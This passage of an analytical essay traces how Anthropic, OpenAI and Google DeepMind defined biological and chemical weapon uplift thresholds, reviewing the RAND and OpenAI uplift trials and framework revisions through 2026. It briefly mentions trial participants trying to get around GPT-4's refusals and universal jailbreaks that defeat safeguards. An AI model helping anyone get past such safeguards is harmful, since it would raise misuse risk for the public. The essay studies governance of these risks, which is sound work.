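Soon afterwards, a pseudonymous writer called 1a3orn tried to find out how much evidence supported the growing concern. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly and named help with biological weapons as one reason. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn followed up the paper's citations on biological risk.

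Some of the citations were only background. The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic gave conclusions without supporting data. Sandbrink's paper reported no experiments and took its example of help with planning from the MIT classroom exercise. The remaining evidence was that exercise, which had no control group, and Anthropic's findings, which nobody outside the company could see. 1a3orn accepted Anthropic's judgement as "more than zero evidence", but not as a sound basis for policy.

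The essay set two tests for any claim that chatbots increase the danger. The model must offer information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn argued that if knowledge made up only 0.1% of the difficulty, a chatbot could remove only that 0.1%. This is a useful test, but knowledge's share of the difficulty depends on the attacker. For someone who already has a laboratory and materials, missing knowledge could be most of the remaining difficulty.

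The first of these tests is for what researchers call marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to openly released models and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk for biosecurity or for several other kinds of misuse. Sandbrink accepted the point about the MIT exercise, noting in a version of his paper revised after October 2023 that the exercise had no group looking for the same information on the internet.

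Defenders replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. One pointed to a footnote in the policy paper stating that it did not claim existing models were too risky. A SecureBio employee agreed that none of the studies showed that current models increased the risk, and hoped to see the Llama experiment repeated with a group that had no chatbot, but added that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and evidence.

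The critics were right about the evidence available in 2023. Their case against the forecasts was weaker, because poor results from GPT-4 or Llama 2 could not show what models would do three years later. The two to three years in Amodei's forecast would end between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

### The first controlled tests

The missing comparison came in January 2024 from RAND, an American research organisation. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams to each plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Twelve of the teams had three members with mixed experience, usually including someone who knew biology and someone who knew language models. In each scenario, one of these teams used only the internet, and the other two also had one of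 two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

Specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biology and for operations. The overall score, called viability, was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that was weak in one respect could not make up for it in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations:

> √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37

An ordinary average would have given it 2.88. RAND also added three teams with less experience, all working on the third scenario.

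| Teams | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed experience (average of four) | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Little knowledge of biology or language models | No team | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Skilled with language models, no biology | No team | No team | 5.24 |

The eight mixed teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than the four without one. The p-value was 0.64, so a gap at least this large would often arise by chance even if the models made no difference. Scores for the internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Model A also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google, so the result partly reflected the model's safeguards.

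The two teams that knew little about biology or language models are more relevant to the novice threshold. They had a chatbot but got the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. This suggests that chatbots had not made up for their inexperience, but RAND had no similar team without a chatbot, so nobody knows whether they would have done even worse without one. The third extra team also lacked biology experience, yet it had the highest score. Mouton and colleagues attributed its performance on the biology mainly to careful reading of the academic literature, not to the model. Its score may be inflated, because only four specialists judged its plan, without the formal review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

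OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024, with 50 experts who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person had up to five hours to answer five written questions covering the stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, designed the questions, and its graders did not know who had used GPT-4. Gryphon had worked with model developers on biological risks since February 2023, according to a written statement to senators by its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande (2023).

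| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research version that did not refuse | Standard version |
| Conversations with a refusal or technical error, by one automated count | About 1% | About 10% |

The experts gained over three times as much in accuracy and twice as much in completeness. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The company noted that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It called the overall effect "at most a mild uplift".

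Only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students spent some of their time trying to get around refusals, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 was simply more useful to experts. A second automated count found a smaller gap in refusals and errors, with 28 among the students and 17 among the experts. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet. The trial fits the order of OpenAI's 2023 scale, which put help to experts with known weapons a level below help to novices, but it cannot confirm that order.

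The trial also failed to reproduce one of the company's findings from March 2023, in which testers reported that GPT-4 saved them hours. In the trial, GPT-4 did not make either group faster, but the questions took only 20 to 30 minutes each, which left less time to save. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information participants could find online without AI, and suggested that access to a laboratory and practical expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles.

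Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their reassuring conclusions. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although it had tested only the planning of one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) more cautiously cited early studies as indicating that 2023 chatbots did not significantly increase the risk. By June 2025, Brent and McKelvey (2025) were arguing in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that newer models did.

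Both trials tested what people could write down. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its work with OpenAI in 2024, it said nobody had assessed how much the newest models, which could handle more than text, might help non-experts create a biological threat. In 2025, researchers studied beginners using chatbots in a laboratory.

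## How did Anthropic's criterion move from non-state attackers to people with basic STEM training?

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight weeks after its chief executive warned the US Senate that AI could widen the range of actors able to carry out a biological attack. In version 1.0, however, Anthropic did not mention novices. It expected the danger to come first from "non-state attackers", a group that includes terrorists with doctorates. Thirteen months later, the company added a reference to people with a basic technical education. That reference has remained in the policy since, though most of the wording around it has changed.

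| Version | Attacker | Weapon | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Non-state attackers expected first | Any means of catastrophe, including hacking | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Search engines and textbooks, without other advanced AI |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | People with a basic technical or STEM background | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | None stated | Online resources of 2023 |
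| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological | "Catastrophic damages" | None stated |

### Version 1.0: almost anyone without a state behind them

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. In September 2023 Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2 and defined only one level above it. A model would reach ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help, or if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe.

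A model could raise that risk by spreading dangerous abilities to more people, by lowering the cost of an attack, or by making new kinds of attack possible. Help to novices falls mainly under the first. A model that saved a trained microbiologist months of expensive work or helped hackers could also have counted. Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and a virologist with graduate training, would have fitted the definition well.

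The remark about non-state attackers was a forecast attached to this definition, not a condition of it. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that the term covered terrorists, hacker groups and industrial spies. The term excluded about ten unnamed groups with the resources or backing of a state, which Anthropic would consider at higher levels, along with states themselves. Industrial spies do not usually build weapons. Anthropic probably included them because it also used the term to set security at ASL-3, which had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal a model's weights.

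Anthropic left the question of who would build a weapon to later work with biosecurity experts, through a written report and a series of workshops. They would first work out which actors might attempt which attacks, and how likely and serious those attacks were. They would then decide which model abilities would raise the risk too far, and only then design tests. Anthropic also suggested controlled trials in which people with "similar levels of expertise to real threat actors" would work with or without a model, but did not specify the level. It warned of disagreement about every step, including which threat models were right.

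This candour left version 1.0 broad but hard to apply. Anyone using it had to choose an attacker before they could run the suggested trial or define a "substantial" increase in risk.

### Version 2.0: a degree, funding and a year

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Its example of such a background was an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

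The new threshold was narrower because help to specialists no longer counted. A model that supplied the expertise Aum's virologist lacked, but could not help a physics graduate succeed, could have met the 2023 definition but not this one. Anthropic also moved hacking to a list of abilities it would investigate without setting a threshold. The wording was broader in one way, since it named no minimum harm. Read literally, it covered a crude chemical weapon that could kill only a handful of people, although the policy as a whole was still about catastrophes.

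Specialists need less help than graduates, so a model would probably reach the 2023 definition sooner, though it is unclear whether anyone could measure this. But Anthropic also changed how it decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 1.0 relied on preset tests designed to trigger early. Version 2.0 required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and to treat the model as over it otherwise, which made safeguards more likely when the evidence was unclear.

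Anthropic worded the threshold differently in a summary table and in an appendix. The table covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix covers help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that could guide a chemistry graduate through producing an agent, but was useless for spreading it, would cross the threshold in the appendix and probably not the one in the table. Anthropic referred readers to the appendix for the full definition, so the wider wording presumably applied. The difference is large in practice, since Aum never mastered spraying its anthrax.

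Only the appendix gives the conditions of the comparison. Anthropic compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

These assumptions remove money and time pressure as obstacles, so knowledge is the main thing a model can add. However, the imagined attacker without the model also has the same money and a year to work. SecureBio's staff estimate that a beginner can learn to run a whole laboratory protocol in weeks to months, so some of these attackers might learn a good deal on their own. Giving attackers more time makes them more dangerous, but it can also reduce the measured uplift.

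Anthropic fixed the date to show how much risk each new generation of models had added since 2023, but admitted that the comparison was hard in practice. It also did not specify in the threshold whether 2023 chatbots counted among that year's online resources. In version 1.0, Anthropic had left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each developer excused its own model by pointing to its rivals. Leaving the status of 2023 chatbots unspecified probably mattered little for the measurement, because they had added little in RAND and OpenAI's trials.

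The change in Anthropic's attitude to rivals was clearer elsewhere in the policy. In 2023 the company wrote that dangerous models from other companies did not justify Anthropic's own models being dangerous. In a footnote to version 2.0, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

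The published sentence was only part of the test. Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", and it kept a list of particular CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It considered the list sensitive and planned to share it only with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the list changed when the public wording did.

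### The missing explanation

In the long changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic explained why it changed its threshold for autonomous models, its testing schedule and its internal reports, but it did not mention the change from non-state attackers to people with basic STEM training. Next to the weapons threshold, it gave one reason for requiring stronger safeguards, which was that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage. It also listed the sources that helped it choose which dangers to cover, including commissioned research, domain experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

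The workshops planned in 2023 may well have led Anthropic to define the attacker as someone with basic STEM training. If so, Anthropic did not report in the policy what the experts concluded or whether any of them argued for a different attacker.

Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic still had to protect it against misuse and theft by non-state attackers. The safeguards therefore had to withstand a terrorist group with its own microbiologists, even though a model's ability to help such a group no longer determined when the safeguards began. The changelog does mention a clarification of which thieves the security standard covered.

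### State programmes and insiders in 2025

In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic named the novice threshold CBRN-3 without changing its definition, and added CBRN-4 above it. CBRN-4 covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs" with their own expert teams, whether through new weapon designs, much faster work or far lower technical barriers. The addition followed Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would consider states at a higher level.

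The working definition of CBRN-4 described a model that raised a team with the skills of recent biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. It did not require the attacker to be a state.

This left a gap between the two thresholds. A private group with several trained biologists and a known agent in mind had too much expertise to fall under CBRN-3, and CBRN-4 would apply only if the model lifted the group close to the standard of the best state programmes. A model that can take a graduate through the whole task can usually help a specialist too, and the CBRN-3 safeguards were not limited to novices, so the gap matters mainly for a model that can help specialists but not graduates. Such a model might have reached ASL-3 under the 2023 definition.

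Anthropic said it added CBRN-4 to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards. It expected those abilities to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet described what these would involve. In the same version of its policy, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. It promised to review the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

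Version 2.2 followed six weeks later, in the month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It left both weapons thresholds unchanged, but it contains the clearest evidence of how Anthropic understood the lower one. Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee a state had compromised. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

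Anthropic reasoned that the CBRN-3 threat models involve large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than from theft. It also judged that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly change the risk.

This follows fairly directly from choosing novices as the attackers, since a spy who steals a model for one government does not share it with thousands of graduates. The argument is weaker for a thief who publishes the weights, because a single theft could then give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that as it might fix a jailbreak.

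### Version 3.0: known weapons and catastrophic damage

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The entry tier still concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, but it now covered only "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The table no longer included nuclear and radiological weapons. The quoted wording is from version 3.1, for which Anthropic recorded no change to the weapons tiers.

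The restriction to known weapons excluded few cases, because a graduate who needs help with a documented agent is unlikely to be designing a new one. The restriction on harm could exclude more. In 2023 Anthropic used "catastrophic" for events on the scale of thousands of deaths. It now uses "catastrophic risk" for "the most severe potential harms", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and asks readers to take the term in its plain meaning. An attack that killed 3,000 people would have met the 2023 definition, but it is a matter of judgement whether it meets the new one.

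Anthropic removed the appendix with the detailed thresholds, and the entry tier no longer mentions the 2023 baseline, the funding or the year. Only the summary table's phrase "create/obtain and deploy" remained, so, read literally, the tier now requires the model to help with using a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. Anthropic may also now assume an attacker with less money. In its announcement of version 3.0, it described ASL-3 as mainly a defence against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise", whereas version 2.0 had assumed that they had funding.

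Anthropic did not explain these wording changes in the announcement, though it did explain why it had changed the policy's structure. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models had ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

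Part of this difficulty comes from the threshold itself. Unlike the 2023 wording, the 2024 wording described people whom researchers could recruit for a trial. But a direct test of what a graduate could achieve in up to a year might take a year, and developers release new models every few months.

The company's other reasons were political and practical. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". The company considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to satisfy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

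The separation brought back some of the attackers whom version 2.0 had removed from the novice tier. Once a model reaches that tier, Anthropic recommends that its developer argue convincingly that the model will not make catastrophic attacks by "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely. The recommendation is not limited to attackers without training, so it also covers a small team of microbiologists.

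The recommendation on theft is weaker than the old requirement. It covers precautions against opportunistic thieves, which is roughly what Anthropic had expected of ASL-2. ASL-3 security also had to resist determined non-state attackers. A rival that followed only the recommendation could therefore do less than Anthropic, which still plans to keep its ASL-3 protections.

### From state programmes to missing specialists

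Version 3.0 also replaced CBRN-4, before Anthropic had decided what ASL-4 safeguards would be. The new tier concerned new chemical or biological weapons, and the attackers no longer had to be states. Anthropic's example was "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". But the damage had to go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model that greatly sped up a government's work on a known agent could have met CBRN-4 but would not have met the new tier.

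Anthropic had also expected to need ASL-4 safeguards, but it now planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share proposals for early detection with policymakers. For the industry as a whole, it recommended security strong enough that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to succeed, which was much stronger than existing security.

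Anthropic revised the tier again in version 3.3, in May 2026. A model now reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic imagines a well-funded team of scientists that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. With the model, the team could do everything from designing and testing an agent to spreading it.

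The revision lowered the damage a weapon must be able to cause to a level comparable to that of COVID-19. It also raised the amount of help the model must give, so speeding up the team's work is no longer enough if the team still needs the specialist. Anthropic also specified that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, which for this tier answers the question about chatbots that version 2.0 had left open.

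The only reason Anthropic gave in the changelog was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a separate section on the change.

The upper tier now works much like the novice tier, with the model supplying expertise the attackers lack. It gives a graduate the knowledge of a trained specialist, or a team of specialists the knowledge of one exceptional colleague. This makes the upper tier easier to picture than "substantial uplift" to a state programme, but it also extends the assumption that expertise belongs to individuals and that a model can replace the missing person, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes. Anthropic partly allows for her objection by requiring the team to complete the whole process, so a model that offered brilliant designs to a team unable to carry them out would not reach the tier.

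Anthropic left both weapons tiers unchanged in version 3.4, the July 2026 update, which dealt mainly with automated AI research and the company's risk reports.

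## How did novices become the first tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, covered help to novices with basic scientific training ten months before Anthropic's framework did. It graded help with CBRN weapons on four levels, and ranked helping novices above helping trained experts with known weapons. Version 2, from April 2025, has only two levels, and helping novices is the lower one.

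### Four levels in the 2023 beta

A model reached a level if it met any one of the conditions for it.

| Level | What the model can do | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offer about as much help as textbooks and search engines | Little changes, because those resources already exist |
| Medium | Meaningfully help existing experts make a known weapon | Experts learn faster, but they already have expertise and a reputation |
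| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or meaningfully help people with basic training make a weapon | A weak new threat may be an early sign of catastrophic ones; many more people could make weapons |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, meaningfully help anyone make a known weapon, or complete the full production cycle without people | Millions could die; access could spread no further; attacks could reach an unprecedented scale |

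High therefore covered both novices and experts working on new threats. A model that was useless to students would still have reached High if it could help a virologist create a new threat, even a fairly weak one. OpenAI included this case as an early warning, because vaccines and other defences against a new threat might be poor or missing.

OpenAI gave two reasons for ranking experts working on known weapons lower. The first, that people who already have the expertise gain less from a model, is plausible. The second, their reputation, is weaker. OpenAI did not explain it, but presumably meant that established scientists have careers to lose. If the US Justice Department was right, that did not stop an established scientist from sending the 2001 anthrax letters.

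OpenAI called its estimates of these levels speculative. For hacking, it suggested a measure for Medium, such as more than doubling the speed at which professionals complete important tasks. For known weapons, it instead used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" at Medium, High and Critical, so the levels differed mainly in how much training the user had. Stein-Perlman later complained that OpenAI did not say what share of novices a model must enable, and that complaint also applies to the beta.

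OpenAI sketched some tests in an illustrative scorecard. Biologists with doctorates and undergraduates who had taken some biology would attempt a written planning task, and a model would stay at Low if it gave neither group an advantage over a search engine. OpenAI left the scores blank, but its January 2024 trial with experts and students had much the same design. If experts also gained more than students from stronger models, those models would reach Medium some time before they reached the novice part of High.

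### What each level required

OpenAI planned to score every model without safeguards and again with them. The first score would determine how well the company had to protect the model from theft, and the second whether it could release the model or keep developing it.

| Level | If the model scores this without safeguards | If it still scores this with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | No added duty | OpenAI may release it |
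| High | Harden security against theft | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Harden security, and show that the model will not start such tasks uninstructed | OpenAI may not develop it further, except to make it safer |

The duties at High also applied to models that OpenAI forecast would reach that level, so work on safeguards could begin before a model was dangerous. A rise from Low to Medium required no safeguards. OpenAI would have recorded the change in the scorecard, and staff sent the company's leaders and board a monthly report on their findings.

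Medium did have one use as a release limit, since OpenAI had to bring a more dangerous model down to that level before releasing it. For example, a model that could guide a biology student to a weapon would score High. If OpenAI then added filters that stopped students but still let a skilled virologist extract useful advice about a known agent, the model would score Medium, and OpenAI could sell access to it. The beta therefore allowed products that still helped experts with known weapons even with all the safeguards in place. OpenAI could also bring a model down to Medium by restricting it to trusted users.

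High was therefore already the entry tier in 2023, but novices were not the only people who could bring a model to it.

In an early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI blogger thezvi thought the document was better than expected but vague in several places, with Critical thresholds that were too high.

### What version 2 removed

In version 2, OpenAI kept the names High and Critical but changed what they covered. A model now reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices enough help to create known threats. OpenAI measures that help against the 2021 baseline, whereas the beta compared models with "existing resources" and set no date.

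OpenAI also added the word "novice" and dropped the beta's example of an introductory biology course, which had given readers some idea of how little training OpenAI had in mind.

The levels now treat several kinds of help differently.

| Who or what the model helps | 2023 beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with a known weapon | Medium | No level |
| People with basic training, with a known weapon | High | High |
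| Anyone at all, with a known weapon | Critical | Not named, but High in practice |
| Experts with a new threat that is not highly dangerous | High | No level |
| Experts with a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |
| Full production cycle without people | Critical for any CBRN threat | Critical for biological threats only |

Novices became the first tier because OpenAI removed the expert level below High and also removed experts from High, which they had shared with novices. The novice clause itself changed much less. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate list for further research and limited the clause to known biological and chemical threats.

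According to version 2, High covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks, while Critical covers a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A known weapon falls under High no matter who makes it. It is fairly clear that this is why helping the general public make one no longer counts as Critical, although OpenAI did not mention that change in its list of revisions.

The change matters because Critical is the only tier at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model that could guide an accountant to a working weapon would once have been rated Critical, but is now rated High. Extending that ability from science students to the whole public would greatly increase the number of possible attackers, which OpenAI considered serious enough in 2023 to restrict development. OpenAI could argue, however, that the weapon is no worse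 when an accountant makes it.

Losing the early warning about help to experts probably matters less, because a model that can help a virologist create a new threat can probably also help a student create a documented one, and would then reach High anyway. If that is wrong, a model could help experts create mild new threats without reaching any level.

The harm that OpenAI associated with High also extends beyond novices. OpenAI described more likely and more frequent terrorist attacks by "non-state actors" using known weapons. That group includes trained scientists, so OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, are meant to stop more than novices, even though a model's ability to help novices determines when the safeguards begin.

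### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI's stated reason, in the list of revisions, was that the two levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Its announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the change as streamlining the scale to two thresholds that each lead to specific commitments.

OpenAI implied that the Medium tier had served little purpose, and in practice this was accurate. It wrote that until then even its most advanced models had been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards, so no model had needed to be brought down from High to Medium. On paper, however, Medium did have a function, as the highest risk level at which a model could be released.

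Another revision removed that last use. OpenAI stopped repeating the ability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, calling this a "flawed approach" without saying what the flaw was. One obvious problem is that some safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or banning accounts, do not change a model's answers to test questions.

Staff now write a separate report on the safeguards. They can argue that a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch misuse before it does too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI no longer scores the model a second time with its safeguards in place, so it doesn't need to set a level that the second score must fall to.

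Version 2 also contains a criterion that fits poorly with the old Medium. OpenAI now closely tracks an area of ability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the attacker could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Some experts could already make known weapons, so much of the help they receive would not meet this test. The criterion is at most part of the reason OpenAI dropped Medium, because OpenAI applied it to whole areas such as biology, not to individual levels, and did not offer it as an explanation.

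The source of the new wording is less clear. Anthropic wrote of people "with basic technical backgrounds" in October 2024, and six months later OpenAI wrote of a "basic relevant technical background." The similar phrasing suggests that OpenAI may have borrowed from Anthropic, but the underlying idea had been in OpenAI's beta framework since 2023, before Anthropic used it. OpenAI acknowledged learning from its competitors' updated frameworks. It cited Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its reports on abilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on its criteria, but credited no one for the novice threshold.

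### What the critics objected to

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi made the fullest objection to dropping the lower levels, while accepting much of OpenAI's case. thezvi agreed that every decent model was probably at least at Medium by 2025, and that everyone had accepted OpenAI could release models at that level. But thezvi argued that the four levels had also served as a scale for comparing models. Counting Low as 1 and Critical as 4, thezvi had tentatively placed a 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 1.7 for CBRN. The old levels also gave people a reason to ask how dangerous Medium really was and what might change that.

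OpenAI still promises to publish results for each area it tracks when it releases a major model, so readers can follow some of this progress. However, they no longer get a public label for models that meaningfully help trained people but not yet novices. That label would have been useful as an early warning, though less so once it applied to nearly every new model.

A second objection is that version 2 weakened OpenAI's commitments. The beta barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored High after safeguards. Version 2 allows the release of a model with High abilities if its safeguards are good enough, which thezvi called a large retreat. But the beta also allowed this if the safeguards brought the second score down to Medium, and thezvi concedes in the same post that the change is not functional. The versions differ in how OpenAI shows that the safeguards work. The beta repeated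 the test, which gave a number that others could compare with the first, while version 2 requires a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

OpenAI also set conditions for lowering its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

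Thezvi approved of the weapons thresholds, judging that OpenAI had strengthened them and that the definitions made more sense. A fixed baseline does make the definition of a novice easier to apply. But "strengthened" overlooks the two cases that OpenAI removed from High or Critical, a layperson with a known weapon and an expert with a mild new threat. Thezvi also warned that OpenAI's list of revisions is incomplete, which is true of these changes.

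### The legal framework of May 2026

A year later, OpenAI put help to experts back on the scale in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published alongside its own policy to meet new laws. Tier 1, the lowest of the framework's three CBRN tiers, roughly combines the old Low and Medium levels. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds of version 2.

OpenAI added examples that somewhat clarify the boundary between the lower tiers. A Tier 1 model might summarise scientific literature or give general information that only an expert could act on. A Tier 2 model gives accurate, detailed advice comparable to speaking with a specialist, and helps the user solve problems. A non-specialist would struggle to find such advice elsewhere. The boundary is still blurred because the Tier 1 examples also include step-by-step guidance, which presumably belongs in Tier 2 once it is good enough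 for a novice to succeed with it.

No tier in this document has its own list of safeguards. OpenAI decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and must record its justification and what might invalidate it. Returning experts to the lowest tier therefore created no specific duty, and neither had Medium.

However, the legal document's lower bar for harm, a single incident with more than 50 deaths, could affect the novice tier. If a model could help a chemistry student make a crude weapon capable of killing 60 people, OpenAI would have to consider that risk under the legal document even if the harm did not count as severe under its own policy.

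OpenAI also accepted firmer rules for changing the text. It must assess the legal framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. Rewriting the novice tier would presumably count as material, so OpenAI would have to publish its reasons, which it largely did not do when it rewrote the tier in 2025. The publication rule does not cover the *Preparedness Framework* itself, which OpenAI promises only to review, and potentially update, once a year.

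### A revision still to come

Version 2 was still in force when Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, which it did in hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls but continued some training that did. The same rule applies to weapons, so the case gives some indication of how OpenAI might apply it there.

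OpenAI said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It had not updated it when it placed Astra at that level under the 2025 text.

OpenAI has since made clear that it wants a new version, writing in August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as release. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for the newer practices as work in progress. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new *Preparedness Framework*. The August and September announcements deal with hacking, monitoring and the control of models during training, and OpenAI has not announced any change to the novice threshold.

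## Why did Google DeepMind replace amateurs with low-resourced actors?

Google DeepMind published its first framework five months after OpenAI's beta, and it also included a threshold for people without expertise. Less than nine months later, the company changed the threshold to refer to "low-resourced" actors instead, who can have any level of skill. It did not explain that change. It has given partial reasons for later revisions, but these mostly concern how much harm an attack would do, not who would carry it out.

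| Threshold | Attacker | Help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, amateur level (May 2024) | Non-expert | Developing known biological threats | Severe |
| 1.0, expert level (May 2024) | Expert with a doctorate or more | Developing new biological threats | An incident of "high severity" |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Low-resourced actor | Dual-use scientific protocols | Mass casualties |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (September 2025, April 2026) | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
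| 3.1, Tracked Capability Level (April 2026) | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | "Significant but not severe" |

### Two biological levels, side by side

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) numbered both of its biological thresholds "level 1", so neither ranked above the other. These thresholds closely match the two groups that OpenAI had placed together at High. Neither company required safeguards for a model that only helped experts with known weapons.

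Google DeepMind gave separate reasons for its amateur and expert levels. Many known biological threats were "currently out of the reach of non-experts", who did not know which ones were harmful or how to obtain and use them. A model that filled those gaps could expose society to attacks by "malicious amateurs". For experts, Google DeepMind reasoned that very few biological agents can do exceptional harm, so finding another one, or a way to enhance an existing one, could make a very severe attack or accident more likely. These reasons are close to Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm.

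The company defined an expert as someone with a doctorate or more, but did not define a non-expert. Read literally, the amateur level included a laboratory technician with a master's degree, who would be too well trained to count as a novice under OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording.

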